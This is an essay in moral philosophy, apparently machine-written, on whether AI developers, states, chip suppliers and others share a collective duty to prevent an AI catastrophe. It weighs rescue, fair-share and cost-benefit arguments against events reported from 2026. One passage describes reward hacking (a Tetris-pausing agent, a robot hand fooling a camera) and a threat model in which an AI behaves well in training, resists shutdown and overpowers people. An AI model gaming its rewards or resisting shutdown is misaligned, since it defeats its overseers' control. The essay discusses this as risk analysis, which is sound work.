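# Whether those able to prevent an AI catastrophe have a collective duty to act

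## The question, and who is in a position to act

A small number of companies and governments could make it much less likely that artificial intelligence (AI) causes a catastrophe. The moral question is whether this ability gives them a duty to act, and whether they hold that duty collectively. Suppose several companies are about to train AI systems more capable than any that exist. Each could delay training for a few months or spend more on making its systems safe. All but one are ready to do so, but the last announces that it will go ahead on schedule. The others must now work out whether they owe the same restraint as before, more restraint to make up for the company that refused, or none, since that company may cause the danger anyway.

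Something close to this happened in September 2026. Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow down how quickly they make their models more capable. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. A few days later Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, rejected a coordinated slowdown. Mathur (2026) reported in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* that he said each developer has both the responsibility and the incentive to slow down when safety requires it, and that Meta had delayed its own Muse model for several months without asking anyone else to do the same. The real case is messier than the invented one because Meta turned down the joint plan but claimed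 to have taken precautions anyway.

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that the development or use of AI causes death or loss of control on a vast scale, up to human extinction. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) traces it to four sources: people who deliberately misuse AI, for instance to make a pathogen; competition that pushes companies or states to deploy unsafe systems; accidents inside the organisations that build AI; and AI systems that their makers cannot control. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts, counted a harm as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. That threshold is low for the field, and the paper cites earlier forecasting work that set it at 800 million deaths. Deaths are a better measure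 here than financial losses, because a company or a country could lose $100 billion without anyone dying.

### The terms

A duty is something an actor must do, rather than something that would merely be generous, and the actor acts wrongly if it fails without a good excuse. A collective duty is one that several actors hold together and none could fulfil alone. If three hikers can move a fallen tree off a fourth only by lifting at the same time, no single hiker can have a duty to move it, because none is able to. If anyone has that duty, the three have it together, and each has a duty to do part of the lifting.

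An actor's fair share is the part of a joint burden that it would have to bear if every actor did its part. Because this definition assumes that everyone cooperates, a fair share stays the same size however many actors refuse. How to calculate it, whether by wealth, by contribution to the danger or in some other way, is a separate dispute. A defaulter is an actor that does less than its fair share, and the shortfall is what defaulters leave undone. An actor covers the shortfall when it does more than its fair share to make up for defaulters, which philosophers call taking up the slack.

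Much of the disagreement about AI concerns partial compliance, where some actors fail to do their duty. Two people may agree completely on what each developer should do under full compliance, when all of them cooperate, and still disagree about what the others should do once one refuses.

### Who can act

An able actor is a company, state or other party whose action, alone or together with others, would substantially lower the risk, even without removing it. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities by late 2030 at 21.5% if companies and governments carry on as they are, and at 12% if they make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts. For a catastrophe from competition between developers, the figures were 16.6% and 7%. These are averages of experts' beliefs, which nobody has been able to check against a record of past AI catastrophes.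 The researchers described the efforts only briefly, so the experts may have had quite different measures in mind. Still, the answers suggest that people who know the field expect joint action to roughly halve some of these dangers but leave considerable risk.

The actors most obviously able to prevent a catastrophe are the frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models of their time. The research organisation Epoch AI tracks the five largest in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026): OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. A frontier developer can take precautions with its own models without anyone's permission. It can delay training, as Anthropic did when it put off its next model by at least six weeks, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). It can test a finished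 model and hold it back if the tests go badly. It can guard the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy it. It can also reassign staff. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work and is moving more than a hundred others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

A developer can also lower the risk from models it does not build by sharing its safety methods. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that rivals can adopt a published method, and that when job candidates choose a company for its careful practices, the companies they turned down become more interested in those practices. Amodei runs a company whose strategy depends on these claims being true. A published method also helps only if rivals choose to use it, and a rival in a hurry may not.

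Only states can compel developers. A state that hosts frontier developers can license their work, inspect their laboratories and forbid them to train or release a model. All five of the developers above belong to American companies, so this power lies above all with the US government. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that international law already obliges states to regulate dangerous AI work, including its licensing, operation, security and supervision. Mynavi News describes two waiting periods that Amodei proposed in November 2026. The first is a rule that Anthropic will try out itself. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. The second is a law that would make every company at or near the frontier wait roughly 60 to 90 days after a large jump in capability, and would let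 a regulator extend the wait. Only a state could impose such a wait on Anthropic's competitors. So far the federal government has relied on voluntary commitments, such as those in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026).

Chip makers and data centre owners can withhold the computing power, or "compute", that every AI developer needs. Nvidia's chips make up most of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, which estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of that compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Epoch AI also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on such companies for compute, so these companies could slow them down by refusing to rent it to them.

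Two things limit this power. First, Epoch AI estimates that frontier developers probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, so a developer cut off by one supplier may find another with spare capacity. Second, Google and Meta build frontier models themselves. If either refused to rent compute to a reckless developer, it would be refusing a competitor, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it was acting out of caution or self-interest.

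Other able actors have less direct means. States that host no frontier developer can fund safety research, set conditions for selling AI in their markets and press the host states to act. Some also support building data centres at home. Such "sovereign AI" projects made up about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but Epoch AI notes that companies rather than states appear to own most of them, so the figure overstates what these governments control. Investors can refuse to fund a developer or attach conditions to their money. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to the Ukrainian outlet UA.News in *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. Employees can refuse a task, resign or speak out. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to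 develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development.

The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed assigned the most responsibility for dealing with AI risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They assigned comparatively little to the companies that provide chips, data centres and data, which is surprising given how much those companies could withhold. The survey's definition of "responsibility" may partly explain this, because it combined obligation (how far an actor should lead), capability (whether it has the skills and resources) and causal influence (how far it contributes to the harm). A high rating doesn't show which of these the experts had in mind, and philosophers disagree about whether capability or causal influence creates an obligation.

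Companies also don't seem to worry most about the risks that experts assign to them. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, compared these expert ratings with the risks that companies acknowledge and found no apparent relationship. A company could, however, acknowledge a risk without reducing it, or reduce it without acknowledging it.

### Alone and together

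A developer can make its own models safer, a supplier can turn away a customer, and a state can regulate the companies on its territory. But none of them can slow all frontier AI development alone, at least while capable rivals remain outside its reach. *Pacing the Frontier* says that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace progress across the frontier.

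Even if everyone agreed that all developers should slow down, it would still be difficult to get them to do it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives two reasons. The first is free-riding. Every actor benefits when others invest in safety, so each would rather leave the investment to others. A developer that slows down loses ground to its competitors, while the benefit goes to society at large. The second is that even a company that sincerely wants to cooperate cannot credibly promise to keep up its standards unless someone outside can enforce the promise. Rivals also have limited information about one another. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI has complained that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards.

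The law may also prevent developers from slowing down together. A court might treat an agreement between competitors to slow down as a cartel, and UA.News reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. If it is illegal, even willing developers could not lawfully do it without help from the state, so the group able to act would have to include a government as well as the companies.

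### An example, and four answers

In a hypothetical example that leaves these complications aside, five developers together need to supply 100 units of precaution to prevent a catastrophe. A unit is a fixed amount of precaution, whether delay, money or researchers' time, and it counts the same whoever supplies it. The five are equally wealthy and skilled and have contributed equally to the danger, so each has a fair share of 20 units. Each could supply more than 20 but would bear a heavier burden.

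There are four main views of what these developers owe. Some hold that anyone who can prevent a catastrophe at a bearable sacrifice has a duty to do so, which means that those who comply may have to supply more than 20 units when others supply fewer. Others hold that each developer owes its fair share of the 20 units and no more, whatever the rest do. A third view starts from the duty not to endanger others, rather than the duty to rescue people from a danger one did not create, and so places the duty on those who create the danger. Finally, some argue that no developer need hold back alone, because its rivals would take its place, and that it owes at most conditional restraint, which means holding back only if its rivals do too.

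## The view that being able to prevent a catastrophe creates a duty to do so

The philosopher Peter Singer gave the best-known argument that being able to prevent harm creates a duty to do so. He wrote his 1972 essay *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* while millions of people from East Bengal lacked food and shelter. Singer imagined walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. Wading in would muddy his clothes, but almost everyone agrees that he ought to do it. He thought the principle behind this judgement also requires people in rich countries to give much more to famine relief than they do.

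Singer stated the principle in a strong and a weak form. Under the strong form, anyone who can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance ought to do so. The weak form requires people to act only if they can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. Suppose the rescuer would lose a leg saving the child. The strong form still requires the rescue because a leg matters less than a child's life, but the weak form doesn't because a leg is morally significant. *Justice and responsibility in climate change adaptation research* describes an intermediate version, which requires help whenever the rescuer can reasonably bear the burden and the good done is much larger.

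In all of these versions, the duty doesn't depend on who caused the danger. The passer-by must save the child even though he didn't push her in. Likewise, a chip maker or a government that has never trained an AI model could have a duty to help prevent an AI catastrophe simply because it can.

### From one rescuer to several, and from a certain harm to a risk

Singer thought that being one of many possible rescuers makes no difference to what a person must do. He considered the argument that if everyone gave £5 there would be enough for the refugees, so nobody has to give more than £5. His answer was that this works only if everyone does give £5. If most people give nothing, a larger gift from one person still prevents suffering. (Defenders of the fair-share view dispute this.)

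Any one of the passers-by at a pond could save the child alone, but AI developers are more like hikers who must lift a fallen tree together. To cover them, the principle has to say that if several actors can together prevent something very bad at a bearable sacrifice, they ought to do so together, each doing its part and trying to get the others to do theirs. If one of the five developers refuses to supply its share of the 100 units of precaution needed, the other four can still reach 100 by supplying 25 units each instead of 20. The strong form requires them to do so unless supplying the extra five units each would mean sacrificing something comparable to the catastrophe.

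If three refuse, the remaining two would need to supply 50 units each, which may be more than they have. In that case, their duty depends on whether partial precautions help. If every unit removes a little of the danger, they should supply as many as they can bear to, even if that exceeds their fair share. If anything short of 100 units is useless, they can no longer prevent the catastrophe, and the principle doesn't require them to make a pointless sacrifice.

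The pond case also differs from AI in that the child will certainly drown without help. But suppose the passer-by sees a shape in the water that might be a child or a bag of rubbish. He should still wade in if there is a one in ten chance that it's a child, but he can walk on if the chance is one in a billion. As the danger becomes less likely, the duty weakens and requires less sacrifice.

A rescuer also doesn't need to know who the victim will be. In 1959 Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo, invented the three-point seat belt, and the company let other manufacturers use the design without paying royalties. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) cites estimates that the belt has saved roughly 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone. Volvo could not have known in advance who these people would be, but the belt lowered the chance of death for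 everyone who got into a car, and that seems reason enough to have shared the design.

With these extensions, the argument about AI is as follows:

1. A catastrophe caused by AI would be extremely bad.
2. Some companies and states can together substantially lower the chance of one.
3. They can do this without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance.
4. Actors who can together substantially lower the chance of something extremely bad, without such a sacrifice, have a duty to do so.
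5. Therefore these companies and states have a duty to lower the chance of an AI catastrophe.

Hardly anyone would deny the first premise. The second has some support from the survey by Saeri and colleagues, in which experts expected pragmatic efforts to roughly halve some of the dangers from AI. But the word "can" is problematic here, because every developer is free to slow down but none can make its rivals do so. Some philosophers doubt that a set of rivals has any ability beyond what its members can do separately.

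The third premise is harder to defend than it looks, because slowing AI down could delay medicines and other inventions that save lives. If precautions cost only money, the comparison with millions of deaths would be easy. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. They give the example of the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London who invented obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations to protect their business. The forceps might have saved mothers and babies who died during that time. Someone who accepts Singer's principle has to count such deaths too, because the developer of a life-saving technology, like the passer-by at the pond, can prevent deaths.

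So the third premise depends on how much a precaution lowers the risk and how much good it delays. Suppose a six-month pause would cause 100,000 deaths by delaying new treatments, but would also cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills five billion people by 0.01 percentage points. That cut saves 500,000 lives in expectation, which is the average across possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. The strong form would then require the pause, but the weak form wouldn't, since 100,000 lives are plainly significant. These numbers are invented, and nobody has reliable real ones. A precaution that delays no benefits, such as guarding a model's weights against thieves, avoids this trade-off.

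Critics of the fourth premise reject the moral principle itself. Some accept a duty not to harm strangers but deny any duty to help them. Anyone who holds this view has to accept that the passer-by may let the child drown, which few people are willing to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Justice* reports a similar objection to making wealthy countries pay for climate policy simply because they can.

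Others think that Singer's principle is too demanding. There is always another person to save, so someone who followed the strong form could end up giving away most of what they own and abandoning most of what they care about. This objection is serious when the duty falls on individuals, but weaker when it falls on a company or a state, which has no personal life to sacrifice. Its employees, shareholders and citizens do, but a large organisation can usually divide a loss among so many people that none of them has to give up very much.

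### Starting with the harm or starting with the burden

People who accept the argument could still reason in two ways about what each actor must do. Caney (2014) distinguished them for climate change in *Two Kinds of Climate Justice*. Burden-sharing justice starts with the actors who have duties and divides the burden of dealing with the problem fairly among them, so each is responsible for doing its share. Harm-avoidance justice starts with the people in danger and works back from what would protect them to who must do what.

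The political philosopher David Miller (2008) offers a clear example of the burden-sharing approach. He looks for principles for what every person or group should do to keep emissions "below the level at which damaging climate change occurs". These principles would prevent the damage if everyone followed them, but they don't cover what a country should do if its neighbours ignore them.

In *Existential Risk, Climate Change, and Nonideal Justice*, McLaughlin (2024) argues that most of the philosophical debate on climate justice assumes some limit that climate change must not exceed, and is then about how to share the costs of staying within it. Some philosophers say that climate change must not prolong global poverty, and others say that it must leave future people enough for a decent life. Staying within either limit requires much more than avoiding human extinction, so anyone who assumes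 that the world will do so has also assumed that there will be no catastrophe. McLaughlin thinks that this is why climate philosophers rarely discuss extinction, though he admits that he can't prove it beyond doubt.

The assumption fails when countries don't comply. According to McLaughlin, the world has already missed, or will unavoidably miss, even the least demanding of these limits. We then have to consider the possibility of catastrophe again, and a theory about fair shares offers little guidance on it.

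Caney (2016), in *The Struggle for Climate Justice in a Non-Ideal World*, explains why non-compliance must leave a gap. A just plan gives people the protection they are entitled to, requires no more total effort than that protection takes, and divides the effort fairly. If one actor does less than its share, either the people in danger get less protection or someone else does more. Caney lists giving the extra work to others as one of six possible responses.

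Caney came to put more emphasis on avoiding harm. According to Zellentin's *Climate change and international ethics*, early debates were mostly about fair shares. After scientists made clear how far and how fast emissions had to fall, Caney and the philosopher Henry Shue argued that preventing harm had to come first. They still cared about fairness, but thought it mattered less for the moment than whether anyone was doing enough.

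The case for starting with the harm is even stronger for AI than for climate change. Climate philosophers could set catastrophe aside because the lesser harms of climate change are enough to justify cutting emissions. With catastrophic AI risk, the catastrophe is the harm that the duty is supposed to prevent, so a theory that assumes it won't happen leaves out the problem the duty is meant to address.

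Suppose one of the five developers refuses to supply its 20 units. Someone who started with the burden would still tell the other four to supply only 20 each, leaving 20 missing. Someone who started with the harm would look for a way to make up the shortfall. The other four developers might supply more, or an actor left out of the original division might help, such as a government that can compel the fifth developer or a data centre owner that can refuse to rent it compute.

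It also separates who should act from who should pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of developing countries that use clean technology while richer countries cover the cost. A government could similarly pay careful developers for part of what a delay costs them, and later recover the money from those that refused to delay. The careful developers would then do more than their share of the work without having to pay more than their share for it.

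An approach that starts with the harm needs a target, though, and AI lacks a good one. Governments agreed in Paris to hold warming well below 2°C, and scientists can measure whether they succeed. Governments have no comparable agreement on how much catastrophic AI risk is acceptable, and no instrument measures that risk. The approach also doesn't settle what the four compliant developers owe. Someone could agree that preventing the catastrophe matters most and still think it unfair to make those four supply the fifth developer's 20 units.

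### What happens when the first bearer fails

If a duty can pass from one actor to another, the actors need some idea of who takes it on next. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron described a right as the source of "successive waves of duty". The right not to be tortured gives everyone a duty not to torture, but it also gives people duties to watch for torture, rescue its victims and punish those responsible. These further duties come from the same right, so they remain when someone breaks the first one, which is arguably when people need them most.

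Waldron's idea applies to a difficulty that Gabriel and Kasirzadeh raise about human rights and technology. They hold that people have positive duties to help those who lack what they need for a minimally decent life, but acknowledge that it's unclear who has these duties. People originally thought that upholding human rights was mainly a job for states, so one might doubt that technologists have such duties. Waldron's view allows both states and technologists to have them, in some order.

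For AI, the duty would fall first on the developer of a dangerous model, because it has the most direct control. If the developer fails to take precautions, the duty passes to the next most able actor, probably the state where the developer is based. If that state does nothing, the duty passes to other states, the companies that supply chips and data centres, and perhaps investors and employees. The developer still has to take precautions even after others acquire the duty, and is to blame if it doesn't.

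This order raises a problem of timing. When a lifeguard fails to act, another swimmer can see this and jump in. But a developer's failure might become visible only after it has released the model, when it is too late for anyone else to prevent the harm. Those next in line therefore have to prepare while the developer might still do its duty, for example by passing laws that let a regulator stop a release, and act once the developer is likely enough to fail.

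Later bearers of the duty may also be less able to prevent a catastrophe. A developer could fix a flaw in its own model with a few weeks of work, while a foreign government might have only crude tools such as trade restrictions. Prevention can become more burdensome and less likely to succeed each time the duty passes to another actor. Because the duty depends on both the burden and the chance of success, it may not reach the last actor on the list. A small state with no data centres and no large market may have little duty beyond speaking up.

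### How probable the danger must be

The Stanford Encyclopedia describes two main approaches to deciding when a possible disaster is probable enough to require action. The first is to multiply the value of each of a policy's possible outcomes by its probability, add the results, and choose the policy with the highest total, which economists call its expected value. On this approach, no probability is too small to count, but a smaller probability justifies a smaller sacrifice. Some philosophers object that nobody has reliable probabilities for unprecedented events.

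The alternative is a precautionary principle, which can require action without a precise probability. Henry Shue's version has three conditions. The possible loss must be massive. It must also be likely enough, and Shue considers it likely enough when people understand how it would happen and can see the conditions for it building up. Finally, prevention must not cost too much, given the size of the loss and other important uses of the money. When all three conditions hold, he thinks people should urgently make the disaster less likely, until further efforts would cost too much.

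AI clearly meets the condition about massive loss, but it is less clear whether people understand how the loss would happen. Shulman and Thornley outline one way it could happen in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* Developers train AI systems by rewarding them for certain outputs, and some systems have found ways to get the reward without doing what the developers wanted. One system paused Tetris forever to avoid losing. Another positioned a robot hand so that it seemed on camera to be completing a task. A much more capable system with the wrong goal might behave well during training, resist being switched off and eventually overpower the people who try to stop it.

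Researchers have seen the early steps of this mechanism in small, harmless cases, but no one has seen the whole sequence. A critic of Shue's principle could say the mechanism is therefore not "well understood". A defender could reply that waiting to see the whole sequence would mean acting too late to prevent the catastrophe. The misuse of AI to make a pathogen fits his conditions more easily, since people already know how diseases spread and kill.

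Expert estimates suggest that the danger is far too large to ignore. Shulman and Thornley mostly use older figures. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in 2020 that there was a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the median estimate for extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment was 5%. Saeri and colleagues reported a higher figure in 2026, 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities, over a much shorter period ending in late 2030. But their figure also counts far smaller disasters, with a threshold of about a million deaths, so the increase doesn't show that experts became more worried.

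Other experts think that a catastrophe is improbable, or that nobody can sensibly estimate its probability. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will transform society over decades rather than suddenly, which leaves time to adapt. They regard a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals as speculative, and they worry that restricting who may build powerful AI would concentrate power and make society more fragile. Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts found that 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but that the experts fell into two camps, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent.

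The surveys may also be unreliable. Shulman and Thornley note that machine learning researchers' answers in an earlier survey changed implausibly when the questions were slightly reworded. And experts who have chosen to work on AI risk probably worry about it more than other experts do.

If the sceptics are right, the duty is less demanding, but it needn't disappear. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a thousand instead of one in ten might have to sacrifice only a hundredth as much to prevent it, but would still have a duty to take precautions that demand little. Narayanan and Kapoor's worry about concentrated power is more fundamental, because it implies that some precautions would make things worse, and no principle of rescue requires people to take those, even if they can.

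### How much the duty may cost

In *Distributive Justice and Climate Change*, Caney asks what balance to strike between protecting people from climate change and avoiding policies that are too burdensome. Shulman and Thornley try to answer a similar question in dollars for catastrophes in general. They consider a set of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that the US government could take over ten years for less than $400 billion. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and assume the measures would lower the chance of one over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

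To put a price on this, Shulman and Thornley use the value of a statistical life, which US agencies derive from what people will pay to make their own death slightly less likely. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $7 million to save one life on average. The US Department of Transportation used values from about $7 million to $16.5 million in 2021, and Shulman and Thornley take the lowest. They also assume that the government pays all the costs at once while the benefit arrives only after ten years, and they discount the benefit by 7% a year.

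| Step in Shulman and Thornley's calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Cut in the chance of a global catastrophe | 0.1 percentage points |
| Cut in each American's risk of death, if 5 in 9 people die | 0.055 percentage points |
| Expected lives saved among 330 million Americans | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million per life | $1.27 trillion |
| Value after discounting at 7% a year for ten years | $646 billion |
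| Part of that value that goes to Americans already alive | $517 billion |
| Cost of the measures | Less than $400 billion |

The benefit exceeds the cost even though the calculation leaves out foreigners and people not yet born. Shulman and Thornley think their assumptions are too cautious and a 0.5 percentage point cut in the risk is a better guess. With that cut, the transportation department's main value of $11.8 million per statistical life, and a discount rate of 3%, the benefit is about $8 trillion, more than 20 times the cost.

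If the United States gains more from this spending than it pays, a duty based on ability asks for no net sacrifice. Its government can act without knowing whether China or anyone else will contribute, and it can't fairly complain that others are taking advantage of it, because the spending is in its own interest anyway. Even the weak form of Singer's principle would then require the spending, as would a government's ordinary duty to protect its own citizens.

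The result depends heavily on the 0.1-point cut, which Shulman and Thornley defend as plausible but don't derive from data. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion they itemise, and most of the rest goes on protection against pandemics. By the same method, though, $10 billion would pay for itself if it cut the chance of a global catastrophe by about 0.0016 percentage points, or one in 65,000.

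The 2026 estimates make a cut of that size look modest. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues expected pragmatic efforts to lower the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities by 9.5 percentage points. If only one in a hundred of the disasters prevented would have killed five billion people, those efforts would lower the chance of a disaster on that scale by about 0.1 points, as much as Shulman and Thornley expect from their whole set of measures. Even a sceptic who puts the chance of such a disaster this decade at 0.1%, and thinks precautions would remove a tenth of it, should value those precautions at about $65 billion to Americans alone. But a long pause in frontier development would be a much greater sacrifice than research funding, since it could reduce growth and delay new medicines, and neither calculation shows that a pause would be worth those losses.

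Some people argue that because extinction would prevent an enormous number of people from ever living, even a tiny reduction in its probability could be worth almost any sacrifice now. Shulman and Thornley avoid this argument because they think governments that followed it would impose extreme sacrifices that voters would never accept.

David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, attacks the argument on its own terms. He starts with a simple model, which he takes from Ord. Each century of human existence has the same value, v. In every century there is the same chance, r, that humanity goes extinct, after which there is no more value. The expected value of the future is then

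v × (1 − r) / r.

If humanity faces a 20% risk in every century, the future is worth only four times as much as one century of human life, compared with 999 times as much if the risk is 0.1%. People who think the risk is high in every century can't also expect humanity to last very long, so they have less to gain from getting it through this century.

Lowering this century's risk by one percentage point is worth 0.01 × v / r, where v is the value of a century of human life and r is the background risk per century. That is half a century of human life if the background risk is 2%, but only a twentieth of a century if it is 20%. The value is lower in a more dangerous world because, even if someone saves humanity from AI, something else will probably destroy it later.

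Many who worry about existential risk reply that humanity is passing through a "time of perils" and that the risk will fall to a very low level once people learn to manage new technologies. The value of reducing risk now then depends heavily on how long the danger lasts. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one, cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth ten centuries of human life. If the risk stays at 20% for ten centuries before falling, the same cut is worth about 1.4 centuries. Thorstad thinks the evidence for such a fall in risk is weak.

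Thorstad's argument limits what the duty can demand without eliminating it. It undermines the claim that preventing extinction is so valuable that those able to do it must sacrifice nearly everything else. But a twentieth of a century is still five years of life for everyone on Earth, which is a lot to gain from reducing the risk by one percentage point. His argument also doesn't refute Shulman and Thornley, who count only Americans, most of them already alive. A person saved from an AI disaster could still die in a nuclear war, but the total risk on their figures is about 2% per decade, so this hardly lowers the value of saving that person.

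The calculation also gives different results for different actors. Shulman and Thornley consider a $1 trillion measure that would cut the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious assumptions, the measure would cost the United States more than the country would gain, but it would be worth the money for a group of countries that shared the cost. A country of five million people, valuing lives as the United States does, would gain just under $10 billion from the same cut. It would have good reason to contribute to a joint effort, but self-interest couldn't justify paying for much of it.

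A developer gains even less, since it bears the cost of delaying a model while nearly all the benefit goes to people who don't own its shares. The argument that those who prevent a catastrophe gain more than they lose therefore gives a large state a reason to act whatever others do, but a company would still be making a real sacrifice. That sacrifice grows if the company must make up for rivals that refuse to act, and the company can fairly ask why it should give up more because they refuse.

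## The view that each owes only a fair share

Defenders of the fair-share view think that a company that has done its part need not do more, even if its rivals have done nothing. They developed the view mostly with famine, poverty and climate change in mind. Applying it requires working out each actor's fair share, and philosophers disagree about that as well.

### Ways of setting the shares

Actors can divide a joint burden equally, or in proportion to how much each contributed to the problem, how much each gained from the activity that caused it, or how much each is able to bear. The five developers in the example were alike in all these respects, so each owed 20 of the 100 units of precaution under any of these principles.

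Suppose instead that the five developers differ. Developer A did the most to create dangerous AI capabilities but has little money left. B makes the largest profits from AI. C belongs to a very rich company that earns most of its money outside AI. D is near the middle on every measure, and E is a small newcomer. They might then owe the following numbers of units.

| Developer | By contribution | By benefit | By ability to pay | Equally |
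|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 25 | 10 | 20 |
| B | 25 | 40 | 15 | 20 |
| C | 15 | 10 | 50 | 20 |
| D | 15 | 15 | 20 | 20 |
| E | 5 | 10 | 5 | 20 |

A owes four times as much when shares are set by contribution as when they are set by ability to pay. C owes only 15 units by contribution but half of the total by ability to pay. If A supplied 15 units, it would exceed its share by ability to pay but fall short of its share by every other principle.

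Each developer would presumably argue for the column that gives it the smallest number. Miller (2008), in *Global Justice and Climate Change*, noticed the same habit in international negotiations, but he doesn't regard it as mere hypocrisy. Once countries have to defend their proposals as fair, none can propose that everyone else act while it does nothing.

In environmental policy, people call the contribution principle "polluter pays". Caney (2010), in *Climate change and the duties of the advantaged*, accepts it but finds three gaps in it. Some of the people who burned the coal and oil are dead, some warming may have natural causes, and some emissions come from people too poor to pay to cut them. Caney calls the harm from these sources the Remainder and thinks that the wealthy should deal with it because they can afford to. The Remainder isn't the fault of the wealthy, but it isn't the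 fault of the poor or of the future victims of climate change either. Someone has to bear it, and the wealthy have the least reason to complain if they do.

Some of the danger from AI is also hard to assign to any current developer, because it comes from published research or from companies that no longer exist. Suppose the five developers created 80% of the danger. If they divided 80 units by contribution and the other 20 by ability to pay, A would owe 34 units, B 23, C 22, D 16 and E 5. Caney would also ask more of those whose wealth came about unjustly, though he gives no formula for how much.

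He uses benefit only to limit what some polluters owe. If people could not have known that their emissions were harmful, it seems harsh to hold them responsible for all the damage, so he would have them owe no more than they gained. If A had created its 40 units of danger in excusable ignorance and gained only 25 units from it, A would owe 25, and someone else would have to supply the other 15. Today's frontier developers can hardly claim ignorance, since some of their own leaders warn about the danger.

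Miller gives past contributions less weight. He imagines ten travellers who load their bags onto a single camel, which collapses when the ninth adds hers. All of them share the responsibility equally, because anyone could have foreseen the collapse and the later travellers had no other way to carry their bags. Early emitters of greenhouse gases, by contrast, knew little about global warming, their emissions alone would have done limited damage, and later generations could have chosen to emit less.

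Joseph Chan, who commented on the lecture, disagreed. He imagined a village that has traded for years by crossing a fallen tree trunk over a ravine. Its neighbours have used the trunk only to get medical help. When the neighbours start to trade as well, everyone discovers that the trunk is too weak and they need a new bridge. Chan thinks the village should pay most of the cost. Miller replies that this assumes every past crossing weakened the trunk. He thinks that if the trunk would have lasted indefinitely under the old pattern of use, the two groups should share the cost, perhaps according to how much each will gain from the new bridge.

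The same dispute could arise over an AI company whose early models were harmless but showed its rivals how to build dangerous ones. By Chan's reasoning, the company owes more than a newcomer does. By Miller's, whether it owes more depends on how much danger its early work would have created if nobody had built on it.

For climate change, Miller mainly favours equal sacrifice, meaning that every country above a poverty line would give up the same amount of economic growth per person. Equal sacrifices can produce very different amounts of precaution. Suppose one of five developers can supply a unit of precaution for $5 million, while the other four need $20 million. If each spends $250 million, the first supplies 50 units and the others supply 12.5 each.

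By this standard, the waiting period Amodei has proposed doesn't divide the burden equally, even if every company near the frontier waits the same number of days. A company that depends on its next model for most of its income would give up far more than one that earns its money mainly from advertising.

Equal sacrifice requires less of actors that took precautions early, because they have already taken the easiest ones and each further precaution is a greater sacrifice. But it can also seem to reward bad behaviour, since a country with very high emissions may have to cut more than others and still end up emitting more per person. Miller replies that the aim is to keep total emissions at a safe level, and that unequal emissions within that total are not wrong in principle. He also suggests calculating each country's sacrifice from its emissions in an earlier year, such as 1990, so that any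 country whose emissions had grown since then would face a larger burden.

He assumes that countries have negotiated a fair agreement with clear public targets, so everyone can see who has defaulted. AI developers have no such targets. In September 2026, Meta rejected a joint slowdown but said that it had delayed its own model. Whether it defaulted depends on what its fair share was, and nobody had set one.

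### Arguments against covering the shortfall

Even when actors agree on their fair shares, some may not do theirs. Miller (2013), in *Taking up the slack?*, gives the example of countries that accept fishing quotas that would stop fish stocks from shrinking further if every country kept to them. If some countries overfish, the others must decide whether to catch less than their quotas allow.

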